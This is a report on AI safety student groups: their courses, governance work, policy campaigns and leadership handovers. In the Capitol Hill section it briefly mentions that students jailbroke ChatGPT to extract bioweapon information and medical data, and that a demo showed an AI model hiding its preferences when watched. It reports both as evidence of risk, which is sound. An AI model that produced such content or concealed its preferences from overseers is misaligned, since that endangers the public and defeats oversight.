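The organizers have scheduled a follow-up conference at ETH for 7 and 8 November 2026 and hope for more than 300 participants. *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026) advertises that the first conference won "Best Event in Swiss AI Weeks", a program of over 230 events. A local performance art group gave the award, so it is better evidence of publicity in Zurich than of an effect on AI safety.

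EPFL, the other Swiss federal institute of technology, has its own group, Safe AI Lausanne. In December 2023, the group's *One year after ChatGPT, navigating the challenges of AI* described it as a recently created student association that was also a "commission" of the local EA group. Students had been active under the name Lausanne AI Alignment since at least the beginning of that year. Safe AI Lausanne may be the same group renamed, but the event pages under the two names don't explain the connection.

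The Lausanne group has attracted senior academics to its public events. One panel included two EPFL professors, one of them the president of the Swiss Science Council. Its regular meetings are much smaller. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026) lists seven attendees. A four-week course in Lausanne that spring drew 16 participants, who read for 40 minutes at the start of each session and had no homework, as at MIT.

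ZAIS wrote in 2025 that it wanted to support new student groups around Switzerland and eventually become a national organization. It has not announced a formal tie to the Lausanne students, whose best-documented outside connection is with France.

### France: from the elite schools to a national center

EffiSciences began in January 2022 among students at the four écoles normales supérieures (ENS), small and highly selective schools that train many of France's researchers. It covered biological risks and climate change as well as AI. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, gives results for each of its activities, including the disappointing ones.

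| Activity | Participants | What the organizers reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 "highly involved" in AI safety |
| Three for-credit courses | 40 | 5 looking to build their skills, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two hackathons | about 150 | 3 "highly involved" |
| Talks | about 250 | about 10 still in contact |

ML4Good is a ten-day camp, usually in a rented house in the countryside, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. For the first days, trainees write code for about seven hours a day, working up from basic tools to building a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. In the evenings they hear talks and summaries of the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings. The camps cost about €900 per trainee, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly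 involved. These figures leave out the organizers' unpaid time, and people who give up ten days for a camp are likely to be keener already than people who enter a hackathon.

The for-credit course, the Turing Seminar, has ten two-hour sessions. EffiSciences taught it at ENS Ulm in Paris, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in MVA, a prestigious master's program in machine learning. Dana and colleagues found it an inefficient way to recruit people, partly because students who wanted a related internship in France could not find one. They kept it because it gave them credibility with the universities. Academic credit may also attract students with little interest in the subject, which would lower the share who continue.

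EffiSciences also tried having four groups of five students, most of them former bootcamp participants, study on their own. The groups could ask for help but never did, and those that met remotely soon stopped meeting. A weekly session at ENS Ulm, with a talk, a discussion and time to work side by side, grew from a couple of people to about 15. Georgia Tech's organizers reached a similar conclusion about self-directed study three years later.

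In March 2024 the AI work led to a separate organization, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety. CeSIA had eight employees within its first year. Its main funders included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation, so it had more varied backing than most American student groups. The European Commission's Erasmus+ education program paid for some of the bootcamps, which now have their own organization.

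Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who led EffiSciences' AI unit, runs CeSIA. According to *CV Segerie 2026* (2026), CeSIA has a team of seven, he still teaches the Turing Seminar, and the ML4Good camp has run more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. He also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty camps of 16 to 20 people would have trained 320 to 400, so the claim is true only if a very high share of participants went into the field, there were many more camps, or many of the professionals came through CeSIA's other work.

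CeSIA now puts most of its effort into policy advocacy, though students at an ENS can still take the course. *How to prevent AI’s 2008 moment* (2026), a CeSIA recruitment notice, lists the organization's goal for the next 18 months as helping to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. The three jobs advertised were in policy analysis, communications and operations.

### The Netherlands: a group in each city

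The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) resembles the American groups more closely. Its only available founding date, 2022, comes from a company profile copied by another website, and nearly all other information about it comes from its own site. The organizers openly discussed the terms of their Open Philanthropy grant, but the site does not give the amount.

An undated team page lists 16 people. Six of them studied law, including one whose research covered a proposed EU directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Others were bachelor's students in AI, and two were doctoral students.

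AISIG, in Groningen, teaches technical and governance versions of its introductory course in person. It has used "AI Safety, Ethics, and Society", a course by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. An older-looking listing on the EA Forum mentions AGI Safety Fundamentals instead, so the group has probably switched syllabuses. After the course, students can join research and discussion groups that meet every two weeks in cafes or offices and aim to produce something, from a blog post to a paper. AISIG has also held a pub quiz and a dinner discussion with other student associations about AI bias, trust in AI and life-or-death decisions. It does not publish attendance figures.

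Delta, TU Delft's university newspaper, is a rare source from outside the groups. Its *Humans of TU Delft* profiled Jan Wehner, a second-year master's student in computer science who was working with other students in the Delft AI Safety Initiative. Patrik Bartak, who once helped coordinate AI safety work in Delft, later became an adviser to AI Safety Amsterdam. The two cities are close enough for an organizer to move between their groups easily. The Amsterdam group has a small team of master's students doing supervised research on the inner workings of AI models.

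The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which supports groups across the continent, has tried to build on these city groups. In *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director*, ENAIS and several Dutch organizers, including the founder of the Eindhoven group, asked for candidates to start a national organization. They were still talking to funders. ENAIS published a similar appeal for a city group in Brussels, and in October 2025 it was looking for a part-time director for itself. Leaders seem to be scarce at every level, although people may also have hesitated to apply for jobs that had no funding yet.

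Student groups in Germany, Scandinavia and Italy have published much less about themselves. In Germany, three organizers worked with EffiSciences in 2023 to set up an ML4Good camp. An organizer at the University of Turin went through the mentoring program that became Pathfinder and said it had given her ideas for her career in AI safety. Neither example shows how a student group there began or how many people it reaches.

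### How conditions differ from the United States

*Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, by an organizer in Zurich, argues for city groups because people stay involved if they can easily meet others nearby who speak their language. Volunteers can run such a group, but they may not know anyone who can offer a member a job. The essay therefore recommends national organizations, which could deal with a country's own universities, companies and ministries and later form an international network. Students could also start nationally where no city has enough interested people, as in Bulgaria, where volunteers began with countrywide courses in 2024 and later built up meetings in Sofia.

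The drawback is the cost of staff. The same essay praises the Alt Protein Project, which gives each of its student groups basic funding of $1,000 a year. One year of the Zurich director's salary would cover that funding for at least 75 groups. The salary could still be worth it if the director finds jobs for people whom volunteers could not have helped. ZAIS plans to follow up with the people it advises, but until it publishes the results, there is little basis for telling other cities to copy it.

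European groups have also kept closer ties to EA than many American ones. EA Switzerland gives career support to people who come through ZAIS and worked with ZAIS to raise money for a director. Open Philanthropy gave EA Switzerland 90,756 francs for a shared workspace in Zurich, probably the one where ZAIS holds its working days. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* favors separating the two communities further, so that AI safety does not crowd out other causes in EA groups. Stanford's EA members had complained of this problem in 2022.

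For-credit courses also exist in the US, where students at Stanford and Berkeley have taught them. The French course is unusual because a nonprofit's staff teach it within established degree programs. CeSIA has called it the only one of its kind in France and perhaps the first in continental Europe since 2022. Ségerie's CV lists it, without qualification, as the first in the European Union.

Accounts of the European groups often mention master's students, but none of the groups publishes its membership by level of study. A few examples from Delft and Amsterdam are not enough to show that European groups have a larger share of master's students than groups elsewhere, since Georgia Tech's courses also attract many of them.

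Language matters most in France. EffiSciences put its introductory talks online in French, but it taught its camps in English and opened them to foreigners, and was impressed by the applicants. CeSIA required fluent French for two of its three jobs in 2026, but not for head of policy analysis. ZAIS required its director to speak English and only preferred German. Work permits were a stricter limit, since ZAIS could consider only Swiss citizens, citizens of countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, and people who already had a Swiss permit. According to the Zurich essay, Britain has made it harder for other Europeans to travel to and work in London, the nearest large center of AI safety research.

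The EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI, gives organizers policy work to do within the EU. CeSIA contributed to every round of drafting of the Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI can comply with the act. Ségerie's CV also lists a role from 2026 to 2028 evaluating risks of harmful manipulation for the EU's AI Office. Undergraduates are unlikely to get that kind of work themselves, but they can take a course from people who do it. The law students at Groningen may have joined for similar reasons, though their profiles mention surveillance, privacy and liability more than the act. Switzerland is outside the EU, and ZAIS's hopes for policy work center on the global AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027.

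## Technical and governance work compared: syllabuses, projects and policy campaigns

Almost every AI safety student group that publishes its program now teaches some governance. But after the introductory course, most groups still offer much more to programmers than to future lawyers or civil servants.

### One course, two courses or two clubs

MIT's student group, MAIA, teaches both technical work and governance in a single course, *AI Safety Fundamentals*. The summer 2026 syllabus has eight weekly topics. Four are technical: giving an AI system the right goal, making sure it adopts that goal, supervising it, and examining its inner workings. One week covers governance, including liability law, export controls and limits on access to computing power. The other three cover forecasts, threats and careers.

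AI Safety USC, the group at the University of Southern California, combined alignment and governance in one curriculum. A single course is easier to staff than two, but the group warned students who knew one subject well that they might find the other less interesting.

Harvard's technical fellowship does not cover governance, which has a separate policy fellowship. Either course can lead to membership of AISST, whose members discuss both alignment research and policy proposals at their weekly meetings. The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) also runs separate technical and policy fellowships. Applicants to its Technical Fellowship in spring 2025 needed to know the basics of machine learning, whereas its Policy Fellowship for spring 2026 required no experience of AI or technology policy. Each CAIAC course lasts eight weeks, with a weekly two-hour meeting and no homework, and students can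 take both.

Several other groups run two courses. Brown's AI safety team, BAIST, describes its technical program as a first step towards a research career. AI Alignment @ Illinois teaches governance and strategy in one course and technical methods in another. Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance student group advertised a Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship on subjects that included warfare, copyright and how to prevent AI-assisted coups.

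Yale has separate clubs for AI policy and alignment. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative started in 2023 and the alignment club a year or two later, so the policy students did not break away from a technical group. According to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, the policy club had more than 200 subscribers in fall 2025 and admitted over 40 students to its six-week course. The alignment club admitted 25 to an eight-week course on safety and catastrophic risk.

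These numbers don't show that policy was more popular, because the alignment club had far more applicants than places and the newspaper does not give the number of applicants to either course. The clubs also have different aims. The policy club's president described its mission as increasing "literacy around AI policy" among students, which is broader than reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

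A drawback of separate clubs is that their members may not meet. When Yale's policy club wanted technical help with a project, its president began talking to a third club, which builds AI projects, rather than to the alignment club. At Harvard or Columbia, a policy student could find a technical partner at a members' meeting.

| Group | Technical work | Governance work | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
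| MIT | Four of eight weeks in a single course | One week | Summer 2026 | MAIA |
| Harvard | Eight-week course | Eight-week course | Spring 2026 | AISST |
| Columbia | Eight-week course | Eight-week course | Spring 2025 (technical), spring 2026 (policy) | CAIAC |
| Yale | Alignment club, 25 fellows | Policy club, over 40 fellows | Fall 2025 | Yale Daily News |
| Brown | Eight-week course | Course of eight sessions | Fall 2024 (technical), fall 2025 (policy) | BAIST |
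| Northwestern | Six-week course | Four or five weekly meetings | Spring 2025 (technical), winter 2026 (governance) | AI Safety & Governance student group at NU |
| Berkeley | Five research projects | Policy course adapted from Harvard's | Fall 2024 (projects), fall 2025 (policy) | BASIS |
| USC | Alignment half of one course; a research reading group | Governance half of the course | Undated | AI Safety USC |
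| Oxford | Dinners, a reading group, project evenings and a bootcamp | Governance program | 2025 to early 2026 | OAISI |
| Nottingham | Has its own organizers | Has its own organizers and a syllabus | Spring 2026 | NAISI |
| Groningen | Technical version of the introductory course | Governance version of the course | Undated | AISIG |
| Zurich | Introductory course and a technical reading group | Some talks, for example on the economics of advanced AI | March 2026 | ZAIS |

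Governance courses have a larger share of student places than they once did. In fall 2022, Harvard and MIT together enrolled about 130 people in the technical fellowship and 15 in governance courses. Harvard's policy course has since drawn more than 100 applicants and accepted about half, much like its technical course. Georgia Tech still had about three technical places for every policy place in 2025–26.

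The difference is greater after the introductory course. Berkeley's fall 2024 projects were in machine learning safety, and Zurich's follow-up reading group is technical. AI Safety USC's *Curriculums* describes a research reading group, led by graduate students and a professor, that was meant to produce papers for leading conferences. Policy students have fewer such options, although Yale's club was trying out policy research groups in 2025.

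### Policy courses with a common source

Several of the policy courses resemble Harvard's. Berkeley's organizers say they adapted theirs from it. Columbia's four discussion questions for spring 2026 are word for word those AISST used in spring 2025. Two of Brown's sessions have the same titles, in the same order, as weeks in Harvard's summer 2025 syllabus. The similarity of these four courses is therefore weak evidence that students on four campuses independently chose the best topics.

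A copied policy course can go out of date quickly because the subject changes fast. A draft of Harvard's summer 2025 syllabus, published by AISST, still included an explanation of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked that January.

By spring 2026 Harvard's organizers had replaced two of their four advertised questions, those on auditing AI systems and on controls built into hardware. The new questions were about liability, competition with China, rules requiring AI companies to disclose information, and whether to aim for a pause in AI development, American dominance or international cooperation. Columbia was still advertising the two older questions, so a student there could have expected a more technical policy course than a student at Harvard.

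### The case for technical work

Many students who come to these groups already study computer science and want to use what they know. In 2022 the USC organizer who wrote to the Harvard and MIT organizers had combined the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings with material from ML Safety Scholars, a course built around coding projects and published research. The organizer thought students preferred the ML Safety Scholars material, especially the coding assignments, but the survey results were not yet in.

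The same organizer asked whether a governance track was worth the effort. Everyone in the USC group was better at technical work than at philosophy, politics or economics. A governance course would mean recruiting a different kind of student, and the organizer wondered whether that time would be better spent on existing members. The Harvard and MIT organizer who replied answered several other questions but not this one.

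The worry was reasonable, because organizers teach best what they know, and a computer science student may struggle to lead a discussion of liability law. The former Oxford leader's experience of trying to serve every discipline is another reason for a small team to concentrate on what it can do well.

Technical work also produces results that people outside the group can judge. Cornell AI Alignment reports that EigenBench, a project by its members, was selected for an oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers with no connection to the club had to approve the paper, whereas policy memos rarely get a comparable review. Students can also list a conference paper on job applications.

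However, reviewers at such a conference mostly judge whether the research is new and sound, not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. A group that values published papers for their own sake may drift towards whatever machine learning research its members can publish.

### The case for governance

A purely technical group may lose people who could be useful. Harvard's and Columbia's technical courses expect students to know basic machine learning concepts, so a law student who has never studied it would have to prepare first. Harvard's policy course has attracted students from the university's law, government and business schools, and doctoral students from Harvard and MIT.

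The USC organizer's reason for doubting a governance track was also partly circular, because a group that teaches only technical material will mostly attract technical students. Georgia Tech's organizers managed to involve public policy students and faculty directly only once they had policy work for them to do. A group's current members are therefore a poor guide to who would join if it offered something else. USC's group later taught governance.

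Students may also be able to take part in policy work sooner than in technical work. Georgia Tech's organizers estimated in 2025 that a good first-year student would need at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job in industry. They also expected AI to become a major issue for voters, particularly because of unemployment, privacy and misuse, and wanted to reach politicians, local business leaders and community leaders before it did. They planned to do this partly by running workshops that other organizations had designed.

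This is a better argument for letting students try policy work early than for expecting quick results. A first-year student can help write a comment on a government plan within weeks, but it takes years to become someone officials call for advice, as it does to become a good researcher.

Governance courses also have more room than interpretability courses for the present harms that critics say the safety movement neglects. Northwestern's governance course covered copyright, and Harvard's summer 2025 readings covered job losses, the concentration of the AI market and inequality between countries.

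I think MIT's single course is the best starting point for a new group run by two or three computer science students. The organizers can ask someone from the law or policy school to lead the governance week and see who comes. If enough people want more, the group can offer a second course, possibly with the same person as facilitator.

### Whether governance students stay longer

The Harvard and MIT organizers ran two weekly governance groups in fall 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that 14 of the 15 participants (93%) were still attending in early December, compared with about 60 of 130 (46%) in the technical fellowship.

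The gap is larger than chance would normally produce. If each governance student had been as likely to leave as a technical student, the probability of at least 14 out of 15 staying would have been about one in 6,000.

But that calculation assumes each student decides alone. In a group of seven or eight, one good facilitator or a few friends who attend together may keep nearly everyone coming. There were only two such groups. The organizers did not publish attendance for each of the 13 technical sections, so we cannot tell whether the best two did as well.

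The students had also chosen which course to take. A reader of the *Update* suspected that most of the 15 were already interested in AI governance and that a larger course would lose more people. This seems likely, since the technical fellowship was nearly nine times as large and probably included many more people who were merely curious.

Georgia Tech's policy course also kept more of its students than its technical course did in 2025–26, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the policy course was more selective too, so its subject may not have been the reason.

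Harvard and Columbia could easily run a better test, because both let students take the two courses at once. Comparing how often the same students attend each course would remove most differences between policy and technical students. Even then, higher attendance would not mean a course did more good. A course that keeps 14 people who already planned to work in policy may change fewer careers than one that loses half its beginners.

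### Answering federal consultations

Georgia Tech's group responded to two Requests for Information in 2024–25, one on the National AI Action Plan and one on the government's strategic plan for AI research and development. The organizers advertised for researchers, chose about 12 members and wrote the responses in roughly three weeks of what they called "panicked meetings". The project led to a permanent governance working group.

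*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* recommends this work to other groups because it takes few resources, gets people on campus involved and leaves a document that later members can use. It does not claim that the work changed either plan. Anyone can respond to a consultation, including large companies with full-time policy staff, so one response from a student club is unlikely to make much difference. The exercise is easier to justify as training, because students have a real deadline and have to turn a general worry about AI into something an agency could do.

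### A day on Capitol Hill

On 24 February 2025, groups from 14 universities showed congressional staff what current AI systems could do. The Center for AI Policy, a self-described nonpartisan Washington organization that campaigned for AI legislation, organized the event. Georgia Tech's students got past ChatGPT's safeguards and made it produce information about biological weapons and reveal sensitive medical data.

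MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes two demonstrations that the MIT students brought. In one, a system collected public information about a business and then phoned it with a realistic artificial voice. The students warned that someone could use the same method to flood emergency lines or swamp congressional offices with calls from invented constituents. The other, based on published research, showed an AI model hiding its preferences when it detected that people were watching.

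The exhibition needed both kinds of student. Building the phone system took technical training, and students interested only in the code might not have had anything to ask Congress for. The MIT students asked for digital watermarks on artificial voices and outside safety audits of the most advanced models. They also wanted companies to show that a system would be safe before developing it.

Few members of Congress seem to have attended. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) names only one, Bill Foster of Illinois, who already supported the event, and otherwise mentions staff. Staff are still a useful audience because they advise members and help draft bills.

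The Center for AI Policy's director said he was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but he said so within two days of the event. More modestly, Georgia Tech's organizers reported that publicity about the trip improved their reputation on campus and revived interest in their governance work.

### Cornell and New York's RAISE Act

Cornell's students went further and campaigned for a particular bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires large AI developers to have a safety plan. The New York senate passed it on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, making New York the second state, after California, with a broad law on the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier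 AI Models*.

The Cornell group says on its website that it "helped canvass support for the bill", but it does not say how many students took part, when they did so or whom they approached. An aide to Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, gave a talk at Cornell about state AI policy, how to get a job in it and what technical people often get wrong about policy. Cornell AI Alignment's listing for the talk, *The State of State AI Policy, with Henry Josephson*, shows 21 attendees.

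It is hard to give the students much credit for the result without knowing what they did. After the legislature passed the bill, the governor also negotiated amendments with the sponsors before signing it, so students who campaigned for the June version may have ended up with a weaker law than they wanted.

The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that Cornell University was a member of the AI Alliance, a coalition that opposed the act, and that the coalition's advertisements against the bill began on 23 November. The AI Alliance argued that the act would threaten open-source AI and drive researchers and businesses out of New York. The Verge asked Cornell and other universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none replied. Membership alone does not show that anyone at Cornell approved the advertisements.

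### Neutrality and the rules on lobbying

The RAISE Act campaign could easily have confused a legislator about Cornell's own position. A student group can reduce that risk by stating clearly that it speaks only for itself, or by having members campaign in their own names. This also protects members who joined to study AI safety but oppose a particular bill.

Disagreements of this kind are likely even among people who worry about AI. The MIT students at the exhibition argued that an AI arms race would have no winners, while Harvard's policy course treats American dominance as one of several strategies for students to weigh. In a talk at a university conference on open-source software, Georgia Tech's organizers argued against releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download and run. Someone later called the talk "provocative", though the organizers thought most of the audience was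 receptive. A student who wants to work on open models might reasonably wonder whether they were still welcome in the group.

US tax law allows charities to spend a limited amount on lobbying on legislation but forbids them to support or oppose candidates. BERI, which holds the money for groups in the Pathfinder Fellowship, is a charity, so it would have to track any of that money a group spent on lobbying. Answering an agency's request for information generally does not count as lobbying under these rules, but urging legislators to vote for a named bill does.

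Students who canvass in their free time cost their funder nothing, so the limit may rarely matter. The ban on supporting candidates could matter more if AI becomes the election issue that Georgia Tech's organizers expect. A club that has praised one politician's bill for a year will need to be careful when that politician runs for office.

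## Which groups outlived their founders: rosters and accounts of handovers

Of 13 groups that students had started by 2023, three have clearly outlived their founders and three more probably have. For most of the rest, public documents don't show who runs them now.

In the table below, a group counts as having survived if people other than its founders ran a course, research program or public event between October 2025 and October 2026. The handover column includes only leadership changes documented on team pages, in news reports or in organizers' accounts, so the true numbers are probably higher.

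| Group | Began | Founders | Organizers in 2026 | Handovers | Latest dated activity | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 2022 | Gaurav Sett | Rocio Perales Valdes (co-director) and others | At least 1 | Courses, spring 2026 | Yes |
| Harvard | Spring 2022 | Alexander Davies | Unknown | At least 1, probably 2 | Course, spring 2026 | Yes |
| Oxford | January 2022, refounded summer 2024 | Unknown (2022); Nick Marsh and Gracie Green (2024) | James Lester (president) and a committee | At least 3 | Bootcamp, June–July 2026 | Yes |
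| MIT | 2022 | Unknown | Anna Krolik (director) and others | At least 1 | Course, fall 2026 | Probably |
| Cambridge | September 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1 | Research program, July 2026 | Probably |
| Wisconsin | Spring 2023 | Ben Hayum and friends | Probably William Anderson (a director) | At least 1 | Symposium, February 2026 | Probably |
| Berkeley | 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Policy course, fall 2025 | Unknown |
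| Stanford | 2022 | Gabriel Mukobi | Unknown | Unknown | None found for 2025–26 | Unknown |
| USC | 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found for 2025–26 | Unknown, may have lapsed |
| Zurich | 2022 | Unknown | Seven volunteers and a paid director's post | Unknown | Reading group, March 2026 | Unknown |
| Lausanne | By early 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Course, spring 2026 | Unknown |
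| Groningen | 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found for 2025–26 | Unknown |
| EffiSciences, France | January 2022 | Students at the écoles normales supérieures | Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie runs CeSIA, which took over the AI work | None found | For-credit course, 2026 | Became a staffed organization |

Between three and 12 of the 13 groups have survived, depending on how many of those with unknown outcomes are still active. The survival rate for all groups of that age is probably lower, since failed groups leave few records.

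### What the rosters show

Oxford's handover is the best documented, because several versions of its team page are still online. OAISI's *Current members*, apparently from spring 2025, lists Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate, as president. Of the two founders, Green had already left the committee, and Marsh was an adviser, on leave from his degree to work for the AI Futures Project, which had just published the forecast *AI 2027*. A later copy of the page lists both as previous members.

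By early 2026 Lester, a committee member the year before, was president. Selva-Radov had become an adviser, and two other committee members had stayed, one of them a doctoral student, so Lester had several people to ask for help. But Lester had been in the first year of a two-year master's degree in spring 2025, and Selva-Radov was now in his final year, so the group has probably needed another president this autumn. Its latest program on record is a bootcamp that OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th* (2026) advertised for 28 June to 10 July.

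Oxford is also the clearest case of a refounding, as the OxAI Safety Hub became OAISI. Harvard's and Zurich's groups have changed their names too, so a survival count based on names alone would miss several groups that are still running.

At Harvard, Davies was still director in March 2023, when The Harvard Crimson gave his graduation year as 2023. A year later, Harvard Magazine identified Gabriel Wu, of the class of 2025, as director. The group seems to have grown in between, from 35 members to about 60 students in research and reading groups, though the second figure may include people who were only taking a course.

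No public page names the leaders of Harvard's AISST in 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Open House Handout* (2025) listed the group among campus organizations, and AISST took applications for its spring 2026 course until 4 February. Any undergraduate who helped start the group in spring 2022 would normally have graduated by 2025, so new people were almost certainly running that course.

MAIA, the MIT group, lists a director, six other board members and nine organizers, but not its founders. Laoudji interviewed Riya Tyagi and Gatlen Culp about the group for *Building Safe AI*, probably in 2025. Neither is on the current list, so there has been at least some turnover.

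Perales Valdes was a second-year student when Georgia Tech profiled the group in April 2026, so she was probably in high school when Sett founded it. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* has nine contributors, including a first-year student, a former organizer who now works at METR, and Perales Valdes.

France followed a different path. Ségerie made EffiSciences' AI work his job, so nobody had to find a student to take over the course.

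### How succession fails

The organizers who pooled their advice in 2024 agreed that succession was a significant challenge. The former Oxford leader's difficult year shows one reason. The group had recruited students for research, so hardly anyone wanted to lead it when it needed a new leader.

The leader described themselves as already busy and stressed, and not good at administration or management, but was still among the best candidates.

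After the first month or so, the leader was no longer especially excited about the group but carried on out of duty. They found it very hard to tell the other organizers, because it felt like a personal failure and they didn't want to let anyone down. That made the problem harder to solve, since the others could hardly offer to take over work they didn't know had become a burden.

The leader later wished the group had started looking for future organizers a year before their own term began, because they might then not have had to take the job.

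Lucy and Josh founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in Canada during their final year as undergraduates, so they knew from the start that they would soon have to hand it over. They still found it hard to identify successors in the time they had, while also running a technical course, a policy reading group, a programming course and five larger events.

The group's team grew from four to 12 over the year, but only one of the 32 students accepted onto the first technical course wanted to help teach the next one, fewer than the founders had hoped. Two people who volunteered at the launch event had become core organizers by the end of the year. At Georgia Tech, however, nearly all the organizers had taken the course. A new group should probably look for successors among its volunteers as well as its best students, because people who enjoy discussing papers may not want to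 do organizing work such as booking rooms.

Lucy and Josh welcomed people with any serious concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction, but intended to emphasize the largest risks. Members who wanted to discuss present-day risks consistently outnumbered those focused on extinction. New leaders usually come from the membership, so a group like this could outlive its founders but serve a different purpose from the one they intended.

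The outgoing leaders wrote their account while handing the group to successors they considered capable, so it can't show whether the handover worked. Finding that out would take at least another year.

Some groups falter before they face a difficult handover. Those at Uppsala, Pennsylvania and USC all seem to have lapsed or nearly lapsed, and none seems to have published an account of what went wrong.

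### Remedies, and which survivors used them

In an early 2025 strategy post for student groups, an organizer recommended choosing successors well in advance and gradually giving them more responsibility. This passes on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which professor will answer an email. Oxford's last known handover followed this pattern. Harvard had a director who was in his third year in March 2024, which left him more than a year to prepare a successor.

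Early planning only works if there are suitable people to choose from. The former Oxford leader wished the group had from the beginning welcomed people who liked organizing, and had asked Oxford's EA group for help even though it felt embarrassing. Teaching is another way to find candidates. CAIAC thanked ten facilitators at the end of its spring 2025 courses at Columbia, so it had ten people who had already shown they would turn up every week.

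Written instructions take little effort and address a different part of the problem. Lucy and Josh advise every organizer to document their role before the school year ends. The strategy post also recommends recording account passwords and past successes and failures. It suggests checking whether an interested student can find out how to apply for a leadership position without asking the current leaders.

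Gatlen described one such job at MIT in *MAIA Co Operations Director Role*. Before each class, the co-operations director had to print the reading packets, book the room, lay everything out and collect the food. They also had to let in latecomers, because the building required an access card, and a new organizer could easily overlook this task.

But some of the instructions depend on particular people. Annie, from the Harvard group, managed the food deliveries, and Gatlen had made the tool that produced the packets. When either left, someone would have to update the document, or dinner might not get ordered under the next director.

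Sharing the leadership makes a group less vulnerable to one person's graduation or exhaustion. When Lucy spent the second semester on a research fellowship in London, the UBC team coped by putting a different person in charge of each program, which was also good practice for when both founders would leave. The former Oxford leader thought the group's biggest successes had come from people who each ran one thing they loved, and wished the group had done more of this. But responsibilities were vague and the leader checked on them only occasionally, so some jobs didn't get done.

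Paid staff can stay after their classmates graduate. They can also leave, as Cambridge's first full-time organizer did after less than a year, but the group could then advertise a salaried job to people outside the university. That is a big advantage over looking for a volunteer at the last meeting of the year. An unpaid successor with a full course load can't match the hours that several Harvard and MIT organizers worked in fall 2022, so they would need to plan a smaller program.

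A parent organization can manage a student group's money, premises and contacts as its members change. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, for example, received $612,470 in December 2023 for the MIT group's office and running costs, so the group's next director didn't have to start by raising money for rent.

Official university status helps a group get rooms, and a registered club usually keeps its booking rights when its leaders change. Lucy and Josh decided not to register UBC AI Safety as an official club because of the bureaucracy, and then struggled all year to find places to meet. They suggest making friends with professors, graduate students or anyone else with special booking rights. That can work for a year or two, but by the time a successor takes over, the friend may have graduated too.

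The public record doesn't show how early most groups chose their leaders or how well they documented their roles, but the other remedies are easier to trace.

| Group that survived or probably did | Shared leadership | Paid staff | Parent organization | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Co-directors | No | None known | Unknown |
| Harvard | Director and program directors | At its parent | CBAI | Not by March 2024 |
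| Oxford | President and committee | Possibly a programme manager | None known since leaving OxAI | Unclear |
| MIT | Board of seven | At its parent | CBAI | Recognized by MIT |
| Cambridge | Co-directors in 2025 | Yes | Meridian | Listed with the students' union |
| Wisconsin | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |

Student groups can survive without paid staff, official recognition or a parent organization. Georgia Tech's group survived without paid staff, Harvard's got through at least one handover before it was officially recognized, and Oxford's carried on after leaving its parent organization. Having a parent organization doesn't guarantee that a group will stay visible. Stanford's group was part of a university research initiative, and there is no public sign of who runs it.

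At least five of the six groups shared the leadership among several people. This isn't enough to show that shared leadership helps a group outlive its founders, because almost all large student clubs have a committee, including many that later close. To find out, we would need to know how groups that closed had organized themselves.

These advantages can also be a result of survival rather than a cause of it. Funders are more willing to pay for staff once a group has a record, and Zurich's volunteers ran their group for about four years before they had money for a director. The six groups also had the advantage of being at large or famous universities with strong computer science departments, where new interested students arrive every autumn.

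### Whether a group should last

Keeping a group alive takes time that its organizers could spend on their own research or training. The 2025 strategy post argued that the most valuable careers to come out of student groups had often been the organizers' own. It therefore advised organizers who do useful research to protect their time for it, and not to give up full-time research to run more events. They might instead hold a reading group on papers they already wanted to read.

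Many organizers have promising careers. Marsh left his studies to work on AI forecasting, and Mukobi founded Stanford's group, then moved into research on evaluating language models and preventing their misuse. But students who start or run an AI safety group are usually among the keenest on campus, so many of them would probably have done well in the field anyway. The claim that their careers are the most valuable is plausible, but even if it's true, organizing may not be the reason.

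The same post also advises students not to let their groups die out. New students arrive each year, powerful AI may take longer than the author expected, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group from nothing. The author wanted the group to continue, but with less of a good researcher's time, so the disagreement with people who want groups to last is smaller than it first appears.

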